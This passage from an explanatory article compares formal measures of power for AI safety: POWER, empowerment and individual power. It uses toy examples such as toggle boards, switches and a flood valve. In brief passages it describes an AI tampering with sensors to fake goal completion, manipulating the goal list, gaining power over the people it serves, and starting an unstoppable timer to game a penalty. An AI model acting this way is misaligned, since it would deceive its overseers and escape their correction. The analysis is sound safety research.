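The toggle board shows that POWER depends heavily on the choice of reward distribution. If every state gets its own random reward, a very patient person with the board can eventually reach the highest-reward arrangement of the 128, so their POWER approaches 128/129, or 0.99. A person with open rooms can choose among five places, which gives 0.83. POWER therefore ranks the useless board first, as empowerment did. If only the four rooms have random rewards and everything else is worth zero, POWER is 0 with the board and 0.80 with the open rooms.

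Turner and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity, noting that a distribution that rewards only a dead end gives the dead end the most POWER. They prove a weaker but more general result. Suppose the options at one state include a copy of the options at another. Then, for any distribution, among all the ways of reassigning its rewards among the states, at least as many give the state with more options the higher POWER as give it the lower. But they add that designers try to specify good reward functions, so the reassignments are not equally likely in practice.

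A measure based on reward can account for how much is at stake, which none of the capacity measures can do. For the switch that cuts power to a million houses, suppose half of the reward functions equal the number of houses with power and the other half equal minus that number. Without the switch, the two halves cancel and the average reward is zero. With it, the agent gets a million under the first half by leaving the power on and zero under the second by cutting it, an average of 500,000. For a switch that controls ten houses, the average is 5.

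POWER assumes that the agent always finds the best course of action, which can exaggerate its abilities. Some lottery ticket would make the reader rich, but it would be odd to say that the reader has the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore offer a version that uses the best behaviour the agent knows instead of the best possible behaviour. Their example is a world with five final states, two of which each require one exact action out of an enormous number. With rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random has a POWER of 0.5. This rises to 0.75 when the agent knows how to reach the other three states, and to 0.83 when it knows how to reach all five.

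All of this applies to an agent that knows which state it is in. Turner and colleagues point out that agents in most real tasks observe the world only partly, and leave those cases to future work.

### Counting attainable goals: individual power

Heitzig and Potham take a similar approach in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, but they measure the power of people so that an AI system can preserve it. They treat a goal g as a set of world states in which a person's wish has come true. The person's capability C(s, g) in state s is

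- 1 if the goal already holds in s,
- 0 if the process has ended without reaching it,
- otherwise γ times the expected capability in the next state.

C is therefore the probability that the person would reach the goal if they pursued it, with a discount for delay. Individual power adds up the capabilities over all the goals on a list:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ.

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours reliable options, and Heitzig and Potham suggest a value of 2. With ζ = 2, a person who is certain to reach whichever of two goals they choose has 1 bit of power. A person with a 50% chance of reaching whichever of four goals they choose has log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits, the same as someone with one certain goal.

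If the list contains the four rooms, and one ignores the discount, open rooms give the person log₂ 4 = 2 bits. With the toggle board every capability is zero, so individual power falls to minus infinity. (Heitzig and Potham avoid infinite values by requiring that at least one goal on the list holds in every state.)

Computing C requires a model of how people behave when they pursue each goal, and the model can include their mistakes. In one example, a robot decides how many options to offer a person, who picks the intended option with odds of e^β to 1 against each of the others. More options serve more goals but also make a wrong choice more likely. The best number is about

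(e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1),

which is 19 for β = 3 and ζ = 2. A robot that maximized the person's empowerment would offer as many options as it could, because the capacity formula takes no account of a person's mistakes.

The behaviour model also helps with scrambled controls. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues consider an interface rewired so that every attempt to reach one goal produces the outcome of another. If a keyboard's keys swap functions, the person's empowerment stays the same, because the keys still have equally distinct effects. Individual power falls sharply, because the person's attempts now fail. POWER wouldn't change either, since it assumes that the person uses the new layout perfectly.

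The two measures are still closely related. Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power is at least as large as empowerment in a one-step choice where ζ = 1, every outcome counts as a goal and the person makes no mistakes. Both equal log₂ k when there are k possible outcomes and no noise, but noise can make them rank situations differently. In 1,000 random 50-state worlds where every outcome was a goal, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues ranked the states by empowerment and by a quantity that increases with individual power. The rank correlation averaged 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

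So most of the improvement on the toggle board comes from the list of goals. If the list included each of the 512 images on an echo screen, the screen would again score 9 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot maximizing this kind of measure can manipulate the choice of goals, so its designers would have to prevent it from changing the list.

Someone must also determine whether a goal has been met. The goals are sets of world states, so turning a camera away from a dirty room doesn't meet the goal of a clean room. But if the system judges cleanliness from the camera's image, putting a picture of a clean room in front of the lens will make it judge that the goal has been met. The measure of individual power also doesn't limit the AI system's own power. Heitzig and Potham mention a robot that does research for a person and gains more power than the person does, because only the robot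 can understand some of the findings.

### The five repairs compared

| Repair | Unsensed influence | Sensor tampering | Trivial variables | Information required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure to the world state | Counted in full | No gain from altering a sensor, but an echo screen still raises the score | Counted | A complete description of the world and of what actions do to it |
| Choose variables by hand | Counted only for the chosen variables | No gain if the values come straight from the world; possible gain if they come from a sensor | Excluded if the chooser foresees them | A list of what matters and a way to track it |
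| Use the present sensor map | Not counted | No gain from altering a sensor; possible gain from altering what reaches it | Counted if the present sensors register them | A model that separates the sensors from the rest of the world |
| Use a learned model | Counted if it leaves traces in the readings or the designers supply it | Discouraged if the score rewards accurate knowledge | Counted unless the specifications exclude them | Enough experience for an accurate model, and specifications that match it |
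| Measure the ability to reach goals | Counted where it affects a goal | No gain if someone can check the goals in the world itself | Excluded if no goal depends on them | A set of goals or rewards and a world model; for individual power, also a model of people's behaviour |

None of the five measures deals with an agent that uses up its options. If a measure had counted the flood valve, starting the valve's unstoppable timer would lower the robot's score, so a penalty on the score would still favour starting the timer.

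Because the repairs change different parts of the formula, designers can combine them. They could count only the water level in the valley, and have the robot compute its influence on that level using a model that includes the valve. With an accurate model, the score would be 1 bit whether the robot's camera faced the grid, an echo screen or a wall. But the designers would have to know about the valve beforehand, and someone would have to decide that the valley's water level counts.
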